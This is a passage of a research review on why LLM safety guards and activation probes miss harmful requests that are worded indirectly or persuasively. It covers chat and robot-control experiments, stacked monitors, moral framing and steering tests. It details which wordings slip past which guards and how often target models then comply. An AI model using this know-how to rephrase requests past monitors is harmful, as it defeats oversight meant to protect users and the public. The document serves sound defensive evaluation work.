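However, the steps change more than tone. The rewriter's instructions allowed an indirect version to use a hypothetical, a story or an innocent pretext, and required the blunt version to state the harmful intent outright, for instance by mentioning that the act is illegal. There is some reason for a guard to rate a declared criminal purpose as worse than a bare question. The experiment measures the combined effect of these devices and has no separate condition for moral justification.

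### Compliance rises as detection falls

Karne sent every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times, as a single message with no system prompt and with reasoning mode off. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests (2%), 71 of the direct ones (11%) and 340 of the indirect ones (53%). A request counted as answered if Gemma complied at least once in the eight tries, so these figures measure what a persistent user could obtain, not how often a single attempt succeeds.

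The guards moved in the opposite direction, with each threshold held at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat messages.

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 89% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 76% | 74% | 59% |

gpt-oss-safeguard, the only reasoning guard of the four, was the least sensitive to wording. It also missed about a quarter of the blunt requests, which the other three almost always caught.

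The guards could still distinguish many of the indirect requests from ordinary messages. WildGuard's AUROC on the indirect requests was 0.96, but it flagged only 54% of them because the softer wording lowered many of their scores below the threshold.

Qwen3Guard also flags harmless requests less often when they are worded indirectly. As a check for the retraining experiments, Karne had 2,000 harmless messages rewritten in the indirect style, and the guard flagged 0.6% of them, compared with 1.4% in their original wording. The guard therefore seems to treat indirectness itself as a sign of safety, and tests on its activations support this.

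### Recall on the requests that the model would answer

Overall recall hides how little some of these flags achieve. Gemma refused 307 of the indirect requests in all eight samples and answered the other 340. Qwen3Guard flagged 55% of the refused requests and 26% of the answered ones:

| Indirect requests | Total | Flagged by Qwen3Guard | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma refuses | 307 | about 169 | about 138 |
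| Gemma answers | 340 | about 88 | about 252 |
| All | 647 | about 257 (40%) | about 390 |

Without the guard, Gemma would still refuse the 169 requests in the first row. The guard contributes only the 88 in the second row, so the useful figure is 26%, not 40%.

The difference is even larger for blunt requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 609 of the 647, which would be an excellent benchmark score. But Gemma would have answered only 12 of the 647, and the guard caught 6 of those. The other 603 or so flags were on requests that Gemma would have refused anyway.

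All four guards caught a smaller share of the answered requests than of the refused ones, however explicit the requests were. On indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones, while WildGuard flagged 63% and 47%. gpt-oss-safeguard came closest to flagging both groups equally, at 63% and 55%, but on direct requests it flagged 78% of the refused and only 39% of the answered.

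A weakness of these ratios is that the answered and refused requests at any one level are different requests. Gemma might answer the mild ones while the guards flag the severe ones, in which case the ratios would mostly reflect severity rather than wording. Karne checked this by dividing the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Pooled over the four guards, the ratio stayed above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. The comparison across wordings is still stronger evidence, because each request serves as its own control, whereas requests within a category may differ in severity.

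Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found a similar gap with 15 target models and a different set of reworded prompts. They set Llama Guard 3's threshold so that it gave as many false alarms as each model's own refusals did. At that setting, it caught about 40% of all the harmful prompts, but 19% of the harmful prompts that the models answered.

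Their study counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases and as "answered" if it didn't, a label that can easily mislead. An outside audit of 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals worded differently from the phrases on the list.

Karne used a language model instead of a phrase list to judge the responses, and two people labelled 300 of them. The people and the judge agreed almost exactly on refusals. In most of the disagreements, the judge had called a response evasive and the people had called it compliant, so the judge's count of answered requests is probably too low.

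Results for whole systems hide the guard's contribution in another way. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that published safety figures add the guard's blocks to the target model's own refusals. Evaluators can easily separate the two, because the model never sees a request that the guard has blocked. In one set of tests, the guard accounted for only 41% to 45% of the refusals credited to the system. To learn what the model would have done with the blocked requests, evaluators still have to run it without the guard, as Karne did.

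### Whether a softer request is a milder one

One objection is that the indirect requests ask for something less harmful, so Gemma was right to answer them and the guards were right to pass them.

Karne tested this on the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their blunt version and answered in a softer one. Two automated graders compared each answer with the original request instead of the softened one. For 297 of the 344 (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

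Two people also read 200 of the answers next to the original requests, without being told that the model might have seen a different wording. One rated 198 of the answers and judged that all of them fulfilled the original request in usable form. The other judged that 194 of the 200 did.

The objection therefore fails for most of these requests. It may hold for some of the remaining 47, where at least one grader did not find a harmful answer. The human check measured whether an answer was usable, not how much damage it could do.

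The grades also don't show who is asking, and a novelist could innocently send the same request that a thief would disguise as fiction. This matters less when the answer would contain working instructions, because anyone who receives them can use them. An operator that wants to serve novelists could still reasonably allow some requests that Karne counts as misses.

### How many requests leak, and what stacking guards adds

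Every guard let through a large share of the 344 requests in a wording that Gemma answers:

| Guard | Leaks out of 344 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 321 | 93% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 245 | 71% |
| WildGuard | 177 | 51% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 153 | 44% |

The last figure is the least certain because gpt-oss-safeguard's verdict changed from run to run on 17% to 25% of requests, and because Karne gives 162 leaks instead of 153 in the paper's threshold tables.

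The ranking also depends on which ordinary messages set the threshold. When Karne set it using a different public collection of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildGuard leaked 258 and gpt-oss-safeguard 270, while the other two leaked 330 each.

Operators often run several guards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Karne tested every pair among seven monitors: the four text guards, two probes and Latent Guard. A pair flagged a request if either monitor did. On their own, the two probes and Latent Guard each leaked 259 to 270 requests.

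The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, leaked 108 requests, but the second monitor added false alarms, so the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless messages instead of 1%. With its threshold loosened to flag the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone leaked 116, only eight more than the pair. When Karne tightened both thresholds to keep the pair within 1%, it leaked 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard on its own. All seven monitors together leaked 184.

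Averaging the two monitors' rankings worked better for this pair and cut its leaks to 133 at the 1% limit. None of the other 20 pairs beat the best single guard, even with averaging.

Karne concludes that stacking monitors fails because they miss the same requests, but the paper's figures only partly support this. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed more requests together than they would have if their errors were unrelated, though the excess was small, at most 23 requests. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard both missed the same 163 requests, which is within the margin of error of the 149 expected if their errors were unrelated.

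Two other causes seem at least as important. Each monitor misses so many of these requests that the monitors would often miss the same ones even if their errors were unrelated. The monitors also rarely raise false alarms on the same harmless message, so adding one brings nearly as many new false alarms as it would raise on its own.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven layers of defence against jailbreaks. In all 15 pairs of layers that could be measured, the two layers tended to fail on the same prompts. This pattern almost disappeared when the researchers compared prompts of similar difficulty. Hard prompts defeat many defences at once, and indirect wording may be one reason a prompt is hard.

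### Do other models and other rewordings give the same result?

Karne repeated the main test with a second target model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The model answered 27 blunt requests, 114 direct ones and 482 indirect ones. It refused 470 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer. Each of the four guards let through between 195 and 422 of these. The guards ranked in the same order as before, as expected, since their verdicts don't depend on the target model.

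Both are open models, and Karne tested them only on single messages in English. A commercial system with reasoning switched on and its own system prompt might answer fewer of the indirect requests. A longer conversation could make the aim clearer to a guard or spread it over several harmless-looking messages.

Newer target models are also sensitive to wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five paraphrases each of dual-use requests, which can serve good or bad purposes. On average, a model responded safely to all five paraphrases in 53% of cases and unsafely to all five in 21%. In another 25%, it responded safely to some paraphrases and unsafely to others. The study did not test any guards or grade the paraphrases from blunt to soft.

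*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on paraphrased answers instead of paraphrased requests. Among answers that a guard had confidently labelled unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. The figure was below 1% for answers confidently labelled safe. This supports Karne indirectly, since it shows that guards change their verdicts when the meaning stays the same. But a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some of the reversals may reflect real differences in meaning.

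Karne's study also relied mainly on a language model, Claude Opus 5, to write the versions of each request, help check them, and judge whether Gemma had complied. The human checks make a serious error in the main result unlikely, but they cannot show that real users phrase indirect requests the way Claude does.

### Harmful reasons for ordinary robot tasks

A chatbot may still refuse a harmful request that its guard lets through, but a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) cannot decline, because the model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs only movements. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, from October 2026, Karne and Arjun Balaji tested whether guards recognise harmful instructions to such robots.

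In this study, the task is harmless in itself, and only the stated reason makes the request harmful. One task is to turn on a stove. In the blunt version, the speaker wants to hurt a pet that sits on it. In the direct version, the speaker says that the heat will hurt the pet. In the indirect version, the speaker mentions only that the pet sits on the stove and that they want to teach it a lesson. A harmless control gives an innocent reason, such as cooking dinner. All four versions word the task identically and are about the same length (37 to 41 tokens), unlike Karne's chat requests, which differed in length.

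Claude Opus 5 wrote 15 harmful reasons for each of five tasks in a simulated kitchen, and 51 of the 75 passed checks by two language models. Karne and Balaji then tested 35 of those reasons on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, from five starting layouts each. The robot completed the task in 97% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95% to 97% of runs with a harmful one, however openly the instruction stated the harm.

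A second VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, failed all 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, even when the reason was harmless. It completed the bare task in 19 of 20 runs and could handle short added phrases, but it failed when given a harmless reason of 12 to 14 words. It had been trained on one fixed instruction per task, so its training included no reasons. Without the harmless reasons as controls, these failures would have looked like caution.

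The guards were run at the same thresholds as in the chat study. For a sample of 50 instructions per level, two people also judged whether the speaker intended harm, without knowing which version they were reading.

| Share judged harmful | Blunt | Direct | Indirect | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 100% | 96% | 82% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
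| WildGuard | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, Llama Guard policy | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People recognised harmful intent in 82% of the indirect instructions, but no guard in the table flagged more than 6% of them. The indirect versions are therefore clear enough to judge. A gap in the guards' policies cannot explain the misses, because the guards flagged nearly all the same purposes when the speaker stated them bluntly.

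The robot attempted any instruction that the guard did not flag. With the first three guards, it completed the task without a warning in 87% to 95% of indirect runs and 66% to 97% of direct runs, compared with 3% to 11% of blunt runs. WildGuard flagged no indirect instructions, so its 95% leak rate on them is the same as the robot's success rate.

The people also saw harm in 10% of the harmless controls, while the guards flagged none, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Karne and Balaji found that the chat thresholds also account for part of the gap when they reset them on the 71 harmless robot instructions. When they allowed one false alarm in the 71, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27% of the indirect instructions, WildGuard 33% and Qwen3Guard 4%. When they allowed seven, only 13% of indirect runs got past WildGuard, but 62% still got past Llama Guard 3.

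At that looser setting, WildGuard flagged 5 of the 51 controls, about the same false-alarm rate as the people. It also caught roughly four in five of the indirect instructions, as the people did, based on a leak rate of 13% and the robot completing about 95% of indirect runs. Most of WildGuard's shortfall therefore came from its threshold. Llama Guard 3 separated the indirect instructions from the controls less well, and no setting tested fixed that. These figures are rough because each threshold depends on a handful of harmless instructions.

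### Traces of harmful intent inside the robot models

A probe might catch what the text guards miss if the robot model's activations still carry information about the harmful reason. Developers make a VLA by training a language model first to handle images and then to control a robot. Karne and Balaji put probes on the models at each stage. They trained each probe to separate blunt instructions from harmless controls, and tested it on a kitchen task that was not in its training data.

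The probes separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the language and vision-language models, but less well after robot training:

| Fall in AUROC after robot training | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B to OpenVLA-OFT | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| PaliGemma-3B to π0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The loss was greatest for implied harm, where the text guards were also weakest. When used as a working monitor, the probe on π0.5 flagged only 12% of indirect and 16% of blunt instructions. The rate for blunt instructions is surprisingly low, given that AUROC fell by just 0.03. The threshold was probably the cause. It was set just above the highest score among 40 to 47 harmless examples, so a single unusual example could push it too high.

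The probes may be partly detecting vocabulary rather than intent. A classifier that only counts words, trained on the same instructions, reached an AUROC of 0.97 on the indirect versions. Vocabulary cannot explain the fall after robot training, since every model received the same text. But the information may have survived in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Both VLAs had also received extra training on this simulated kitchen, so the fall may come from that narrow training rather than from robot training in general.

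### Robots that can decline

In an earlier study, *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) also found that VLAs carry out harmful tasks. They paired safe and unsafe tasks that need the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket, and trained four VLAs on the safe tasks only. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. The instructions name the objects that make these tasks dangerous, so a text guard would have more evidence of danger than in Karne and Balaji's kitchen.

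Other robots run on general-purpose models, which can refuse. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six of these models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when answering a chat question about an imagined robot, and in 47% when controlling a simulated arm. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting.

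The increase came almost entirely from the three open-weight models. In the simulator, Qwen3.8-27B acted unsafely in 90% of episodes, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10%. A guard's misses would therefore matter much more for some of these models than for others, although Alt tested the models without a separate guard.

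## Tests of moral and persuasive appeals

The chat and robot experiments varied how openly a request stated its aim. Many real requests also give a reason to comply. A user might say that experts recommend the act, that it serves a legitimate purpose, or that it is fair or a duty. Only claims about what is right or fair are strictly moral framings, and two recent studies that tested guards on persuasive requests did not separate these claims from other reasons.

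### How often Qwen3Guard catches persuasive requests

Karne ran an unmodified Qwen3Guard on 24 public sets of harmful requests, again setting the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of ordinary messages. The guard caught an average of 8% of the requests in five persuasion-framed sets, compared with 68% in three sets that Karne classes as adversarial.

The persuasion-framed sets come from SORRY-Bench, which contains about 440 requests rewritten in many styles, five of them persuasive. The examples below are invented and concern the bicycle theft described earlier.

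| Style | What the wording adds | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority endorsement | Backing from a trusted institution | The city council has published advice on removing bicycle locks |
| Expert endorsement | Backing from a specialist | A locksmith has discussed the subject in an interview |
| Evidence-based persuasion | Facts or statistics | A survey found that most bicycles on the street are abandoned |
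| Logical appeal | An argument for answering | Owners who understand theft can protect their bicycles better |
| Misrepresentation | A false account of the situation | The user pretends to own the bicycle |

The 68% figure is a poor yardstick because the adversarial sets contain different requests. Two of them use jailbreak tactics, and the third consists of the harmful messages in the ToxicChat data set. The other 16 sets make a fairer comparison, since they contain the same SORRY-Bench requests in forms such as slang, misspellings, translations and ciphers. Karne gives no separate average for them, but the published averages imply one:

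$$\frac{24 \times 0.442 - 5 \times 0.081 - 3 \times 0.682}{16} \approx 0.51$$

The guard therefore caught about 51% of these requests in other forms and 8% in persuasive ones. The underlying requests are the same, so the gap cannot be explained by the guard being unfamiliar with their subjects.

The figures still do not isolate the effect of giving a reason, because a persuasive rewrite can also make a request less direct. When Karne retrained the guard on requests that varied in explicitness, none of them from SORRY-Bench, its recall on the persuasion sets rose, so indirect wording probably explains some of the missed requests.

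Karne's harmless test sets did not include the five persuasive styles either, so the results don't show how many sincere professionals the guard would block if a developer lowered its threshold enough to catch these requests.

### Persuasive requests that the target model answers

Mishra and colleagues used 750 persuasion-framed requests from the same collection, so the two studies share some prompts. Persuasion affected the target models as well as the guards. The median of the 15 target models refused about 5% of the persuasive requests, compared with 65% of requests reworded with slang, misspellings or technical terms.

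For three target models, the researchers counted the persuasive requests that each model answered and no monitor flagged. The monitors were Llama Guard 3 and two versions of Latent Guard. One version read the target model's activations at the end of the request, and the other read them just before the reply.

| Target model | Answered and passed by all monitors | Share of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 366 | 49% |
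| Gemma-3-12B | 411 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 568 | 76% |

Most of these cases are probably not leaks. The study counts a request as "answered" whenever the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. An outside language model checked 45 such replies to persuasive requests and classified 4 as giving harmful help. If the same share held for Gemma-3-12B's 411 requests, about 37 would be leaks. That estimate is rough because the 45 replies came from three models, and only Gemma-3-12B is in the table. The sample is also small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

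The phrase list also counted some responses as refusals when they were not. Of the 39 responses to persuasive requests that it flagged, the checking model classified only 17 as real refusals. Many of the other 22 contained an apology from the target model followed by partial help.

By contrast, Karne's human readers found nearly all the answers to indirectly worded requests usable. This could be because Mishra and colleagues collected one reply per request and cut it off after 256 tokens, while Karne collected eight replies of up to 512 tokens. Persuasive wording may also change what the user seems to want. Someone who asks about bicycle theft for the sake of prevention may get advice on choosing a lock, which is a reasonable answer to the question as worded but of little use to a thief.

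### Perceptual misses and policy gaps

A guard can pass a wrongful request for two reasons. The first is a perceptual miss, in which the policy prohibits what the user wants but the guard doesn't detect it in the user's wording. Under Meta's policy, an example would be passing the request about a bicycle theft that the user calls fair. The second is a policy gap, in which the policy doesn't cover the wrong, so the guard has no grounds to flag it however plainly the user describes it. Passing the request for a small lie to a friend would reflect such a gap in Meta's policy.

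Running the guard on both a plain and a persuasive version of the same request helps to tell these apart:

| Plain version | Persuasive version | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Flagged | The guard recognises the request in both forms |
| Flagged | Passed | Perceptual miss, if both versions ask for the same thing |
| Passed | Passed | Policy gap, or a prohibited harm that the guard recognises poorly |
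| Passed | Flagged | The guard reacts to the persuasive language itself |

If the guard allows both versions, a developer can add an explicit rule to the policy and rerun the test. A changed verdict suggests a gap in the original policy. The result is harder to interpret if the verdict stays the same, because some guards largely fail to apply rules that were not in their training data.

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on plain and persuasive versions of the same requests. Of the requests it flagged in plain wording, it flagged only 11% in their persuasive versions. The drop also occurred in harm categories where it had flagged every plain request. Its policy evidently covers those categories, so a policy gap cannot explain the misses there.

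However, rewording reduced Llama Guard 3's AUROC by at most 0.03 when the researchers compared the harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones. The guard still ranked most of the persuasive requests above the harmless ones, but their scores fell below its threshold. Latent Guard's AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.37 on persuasive requests, depending on the target model, so a new threshold would help it less than it would help Llama Guard 3.

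Giving a model a written definition of harm did not solve the problem either. The researchers also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, and gave it a definition of harm and some examples. Persuasion still reversed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had caught in plain wording.

Some of these reversals may have been correct. Mishra and colleagues gave each persuasive version the "harmful" label of the original request. If adding persuasion made some requests milder, a guard was right to pass them, and the true rate of perceptual misses is lower than these figures.

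The distinction matters to developers because a new rule can close a policy gap but won't help a guard that has the right rule and fails to apply it.

### Whether any of these appeals is moral

None of SORRY-Bench's five persuasive styles is moral by definition. Endorsements and statistics make a request seem credible, and misrepresentation supplies false facts. A logical appeal can give a moral reason if it argues that an answer would protect people, and one example in Mishra and colleagues' paper mentions fraud prevention. But neither study records which requests give a moral reason, so their results cannot show whether guards handle those requests better or worse than the rest.

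One of Karne and Balaji's robot instructions comes closer to a moral appeal, because the speaker wants to teach a pet a lesson, which presents the harm as deserved. But the instruction also leaves the harm unstated, so when a guard passes it, either the moral framing or the indirect wording could be the reason.

A researcher could separate the effects of moral framing and indirect phrasing by writing four versions of each request, with the aim stated or implied and with or without a moral reason. In the bicycle example, the key comparison would be between a user who openly asks how to steal the bicycle and one who also says that taking it is only fair. A third user could add a non-moral reason, such as being in a hurry, to show whether any reason would have the same effect. The test would also need harmless requests with similar moral language.

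Neither Karne nor Mishra and colleagues ran this comparison. Their results are good evidence that guards miss many persuasive requests, but don't show whether a moral reason has any effect of its own.

### Moral foundations in models and safety benchmarks

*Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) tested how moral justifications affect a target model's own refusals, rather than the decisions of a separate guard. A moral justification often led a model to answer a harmful request that it had previously refused. Guards may have a similar weakness, since most of them are also language models. But this is an inference, because a guard classifies requests under a policy instead of deciding whether to help.

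Their study builds on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004. According to the theory, moral judgements arise from several innate psychological systems, which culture and experience then shape. The original five foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Later versions added liberty.

People give these foundations different weights, so they can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether someone acted wrongly. If an employee reports a friend for stealing from their employer, someone who cares most about fairness may approve, while someone who puts loyalty first may see a betrayal. An appeal to one foundation can also make a violation of another seem acceptable. Khorramrouz and colleagues give the example of Nazi propaganda, which presented persecution as a defence of the nation's purity.

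The researchers gave five language models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a 32-item survey designed for people, to find out which foundations the models favour. Each model answered every item six times, with the answer options in a different order each time. Scores run from 0 to 5. The questionnaire does not cover the liberty foundation.

| Foundation | Typical violation | Llama 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Phi-4 | GPT-4.1 | Grok-3 |
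|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Hurting or neglecting someone | 4.06 | 4.36 | 4.61 | 3.84 | 3.61 |
| Fairness | Cheating | 4.56 | 4.67 | 4.83 | 4.53 | 4.17 |
| Loyalty | Betraying a friend or group | 3.25 | 2.64 | 2.75 | 2.42 | 3.44 |
| Authority | Defying a legitimate leader | 3.19 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 2.22 | 3.42 |
| Sanctity | Degrading something sacred | 3.42 | 1.92 | 2.08 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

All five models scored highest for fairness and second highest for care, but the gaps between scores varied. GPT-4.1 scored 4.53 for fairness and 1.75 for sanctity, while Grok-3's score for care was only 0.17 above its score for loyalty. The questionnaire measures what a model endorses rather than what it can recognise. A model that rates sanctity as unimportant might still identify an act as a desecration.

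The researchers then had a language model label which moral foundations each of 219 harmful requests violates. The requests came from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which are also used to test guards. In all three collections, violations of care were the most common, followed by fairness, and together they made up the overwhelming majority.

Khorramrouz and colleagues warn that this imbalance may come partly from the labelling model. If language models give most weight to care and fairness, a labelling model may choose those foundations where a person would choose loyalty or sanctity. Many requests also violate several foundations at once. Stealing from an employer, for instance, harms someone, breaks the rules and betrays trust. Human labels would be a useful check, although people have biases too.

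The researchers call for more balanced benchmarks, but even a real imbalance is not necessarily a flaw. Most guard policies list harms and crimes, so a test of those policies should mainly cover harms and crimes. Disloyalty to a friend is usually legal, and many operators would not want a guard to block it.

The imbalance matters more for policies that are supposed to cover unethical conduct in general, such as those of Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. If a benchmark contains few betrayals or desecrations, a guard could miss nearly all of them and still score well. Developers would then have no evidence of either a perceptual miss or a policy gap. Adding such cases would also require care with harmless ones because, as Khorramrouz and colleagues point out, many people ask moral questions in good faith, and stricter filters would turn more of them away.

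### How easily models change their moral judgements

A guard with a broad policy on unethical conduct has to make moral judgements, and studies of general-purpose language models suggest that such judgements can be unstable. Applying these findings to guards is an inference.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They then repeated the questions with a note claiming that experts, or most respondents, preferred one of the answers. The note contained no argument and favoured the correct answer in some cases and the wrong one in others.

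| Response to the strongest notes | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned a correct answer | 32% | 37% |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 40% | 37% |
| Corrections divided by abandonments, averaged over models | 1.58 | 1.04 |

A ratio of 1 means a model follows good and bad advice equally often. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models could partly tell good advice from bad on factual questions, but not on moral ones.

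That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly before seeing any note, about what guessing would produce. If the models were guessing, they had no basis for resisting only the bad advice, so the ratio should be near 1.

Kim and Flanigan tried to rule out ambiguous questions by keeping only those on which at least seven of the nine models agreed. The moral ratio stayed close to 1, at 0.94. But the paper's counts imply that even on these questions the models matched the benchmark only 51% of the time. Because the models mostly agreed with one another, a mismatch between the labels and the questions seems more likely than guessing. The mismatch may have arisen when the researchers converted the original scenarios into a two-answer format. The factual result was not uniform across models, since three of the nine had a ratio below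 1.

A narrower finding still holds despite these problems. An unsupported claim of expert or majority backing changed more than a third of moral answers on average. Claims about experts had a somewhat larger effect than claims about the majority. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B changed only 10% to 15% of their moral answers, while GPT-4o-mini changed more than 60%.

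When asked to reason first, the models abandoned correct moral answers 51% of the time instead of 37%. In most of the failures the researchers examined, the note's claim had become part of the reasoning. Telling the models to judge independently reduced the rate to 16%, but also reduced useful corrections to 17%.

A request that cites a false endorsement might influence a reasoning guard in the same way. Karne's results give some reason to doubt this, since softer wording affected the reasoning guard gpt-oss-safeguard least. That guard also checked each request against a written policy, whereas Kim and Flanigan's models had to rely on their own moral views.

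Longer stories can also shift moral judgements. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on standard moral questions after giving them negative narratives to read. Some narratives drew on real murders, and others described everyday deception, violence or invasions of privacy. The paper reports average falls in accuracy of 12% to 31%. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, dropped from 60% to 49% and Mistral-7B from 53% to 39%, while a 49-billion-parameter NVIDIA model barely changed.

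The main comparison was between a narrative and no narrative, so part of the fall may come from adding a long, irrelevant text. However, the way a story was told also mattered, as first-person narratives had a larger effect than third-person versions of the same events.

The stories made GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B started to condemn harmless everyday behaviour. If guards that read whole conversations react as these models did, a grim but innocent story could make one guard miss a later harmful request and make another block a harmless one.

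A model may also judge an act to be wrong without refusing to help with it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what refusal depends on in OLMo-3, an open model, by copying parts of its internal representation of moral content from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs. As more of this content was copied, the effect on the model's judgements of right and wrong kept growing, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at about the strength of a single cue for harm. In a separate test, removing the internal direction that controls refusal stopped the model from refusing but hardly changed its moral judgements.

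The copying result may not hold for other models, since refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on broader moral content. But if some guards work like OLMo-3, they could pass a request that they would label wrong if prompted to judge it, because its wording contains too little of the harm cue their verdict depends on.

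## What the models' internals show about the cause

Karne also looked inside the target model and two guards to find out why softer wording gets past them. In all three, the internal signal associated with harm weakens as a request becomes less explicit. Shifting one guard's activations towards those that blunt requests produce made it flag indirect requests without any change to their text. This is good evidence that guards judge harm partly by how explicit a request is, though other causes may contribute.

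### Activations, directions and steering

The activations that a probe reads are a list of thousands of numbers for each token, and every layer of the model updates the list. Researchers often measure the activations at the last token of a request because they can reflect the whole request by that point.

A direction is a pattern of change in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request. To find a harm direction, a researcher averages the activations for harmful requests and subtracts the average for harmless ones. If each request had two activations instead of thousands, averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones would give the direction (4, 0). A new request's harm reading is its position along that direction, which in this example depends only on the first number.

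In a steering test, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the input text. A change in the output shows that the direction affects what the model does, which a correlation between the reading along that direction and the output could not establish.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who introduced Latent Guard, found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that target models represent harm and refusal along separate directions. Activations at the last token of a request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer it, while activations at the last token before the reply clustered by whether the model would refuse. Steering a harmless request along the harm direction led models to say that it could cause harm, whereas steering along the refusal direction made them refuse but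 generally did not change whether they described the request as harmful.

Reblitz-Richardson had mixed results with the same kind of test. Steering along the harm direction reversed a third of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements, but none of Llama-3.1-8B's in a run that included random directions of equal strength as a control. A harm direction is therefore useful for measurement, but it may not correspond to a concept of harm in every model.

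### The harm reading falls as the wording softens

Karne took harm readings for the indirect, direct and blunt versions of all 647 requests. The unit is the standard deviation of the readings for 10,000 ordinary messages. The averages below combine Karne's separate figures for answered and refused requests.

| Model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Level that 1% of ordinary messages exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
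| Gemma-4-31B-IT (target model) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Each model has its own scale, so readings can be compared only within a row. In every row, the reading is higher for more explicit requests, and the average reading for indirect requests is at or below the level in the last column. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For these requests, the reading dropped from the blunt version to the softer one by 3.8 units in Gemma and 2.1 in Qwen3Guard.

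Monitors that use the target model's activations have the same weakness. Latent Guard, which applies a threshold to this reading in Gemma, flagged 66% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 24% of those it answered. The simpler probe flagged 67% and 21%, and the probe that weighs tokens flagged 71% and 22%. The detection rate fell proportionally more from refused to answered requests for all three monitors than for any text guard except Llama Guard 3.

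The harm reading accounts for almost all of Llama Guard 3's verdicts. A threshold on the reading alone would flag 3% of the answered indirect requests and 23% of the refused ones, and the guard flags 4% and 26%. For Qwen3Guard, the same method would flag 13% and 40%, but the guard flags 26% and 55%, so its verdicts must also depend on other information.

These readings could mislead if the harmful examples used to compute the direction were mostly overt, because the subtraction would then mix explicitness into the "harm" direction. The reading would be lower for indirect requests even if the model recognised them as equally harmful. The steering test is more informative because it measures the guard's verdict.

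### Steering a guard without changing the text

Karne took half of the requests and calculated the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one. This gave an explicitness direction, which Karne added to the activations of indirect requests from the other half, using only requests that Gemma answers:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, s \, e$$

*h* is the original activation, *e* is the explicitness direction scaled to length 1, and *s* is the average distance that activations move between the two versions. α controls the strength of the push, so α = 1 moves the activation by *s* in the direction from indirect to blunt. Karne applied the push to every token of the request at eight layers.

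| Share of answered indirect requests flagged | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness direction | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Same, with the harm component removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness direction from harmless text | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random direction | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

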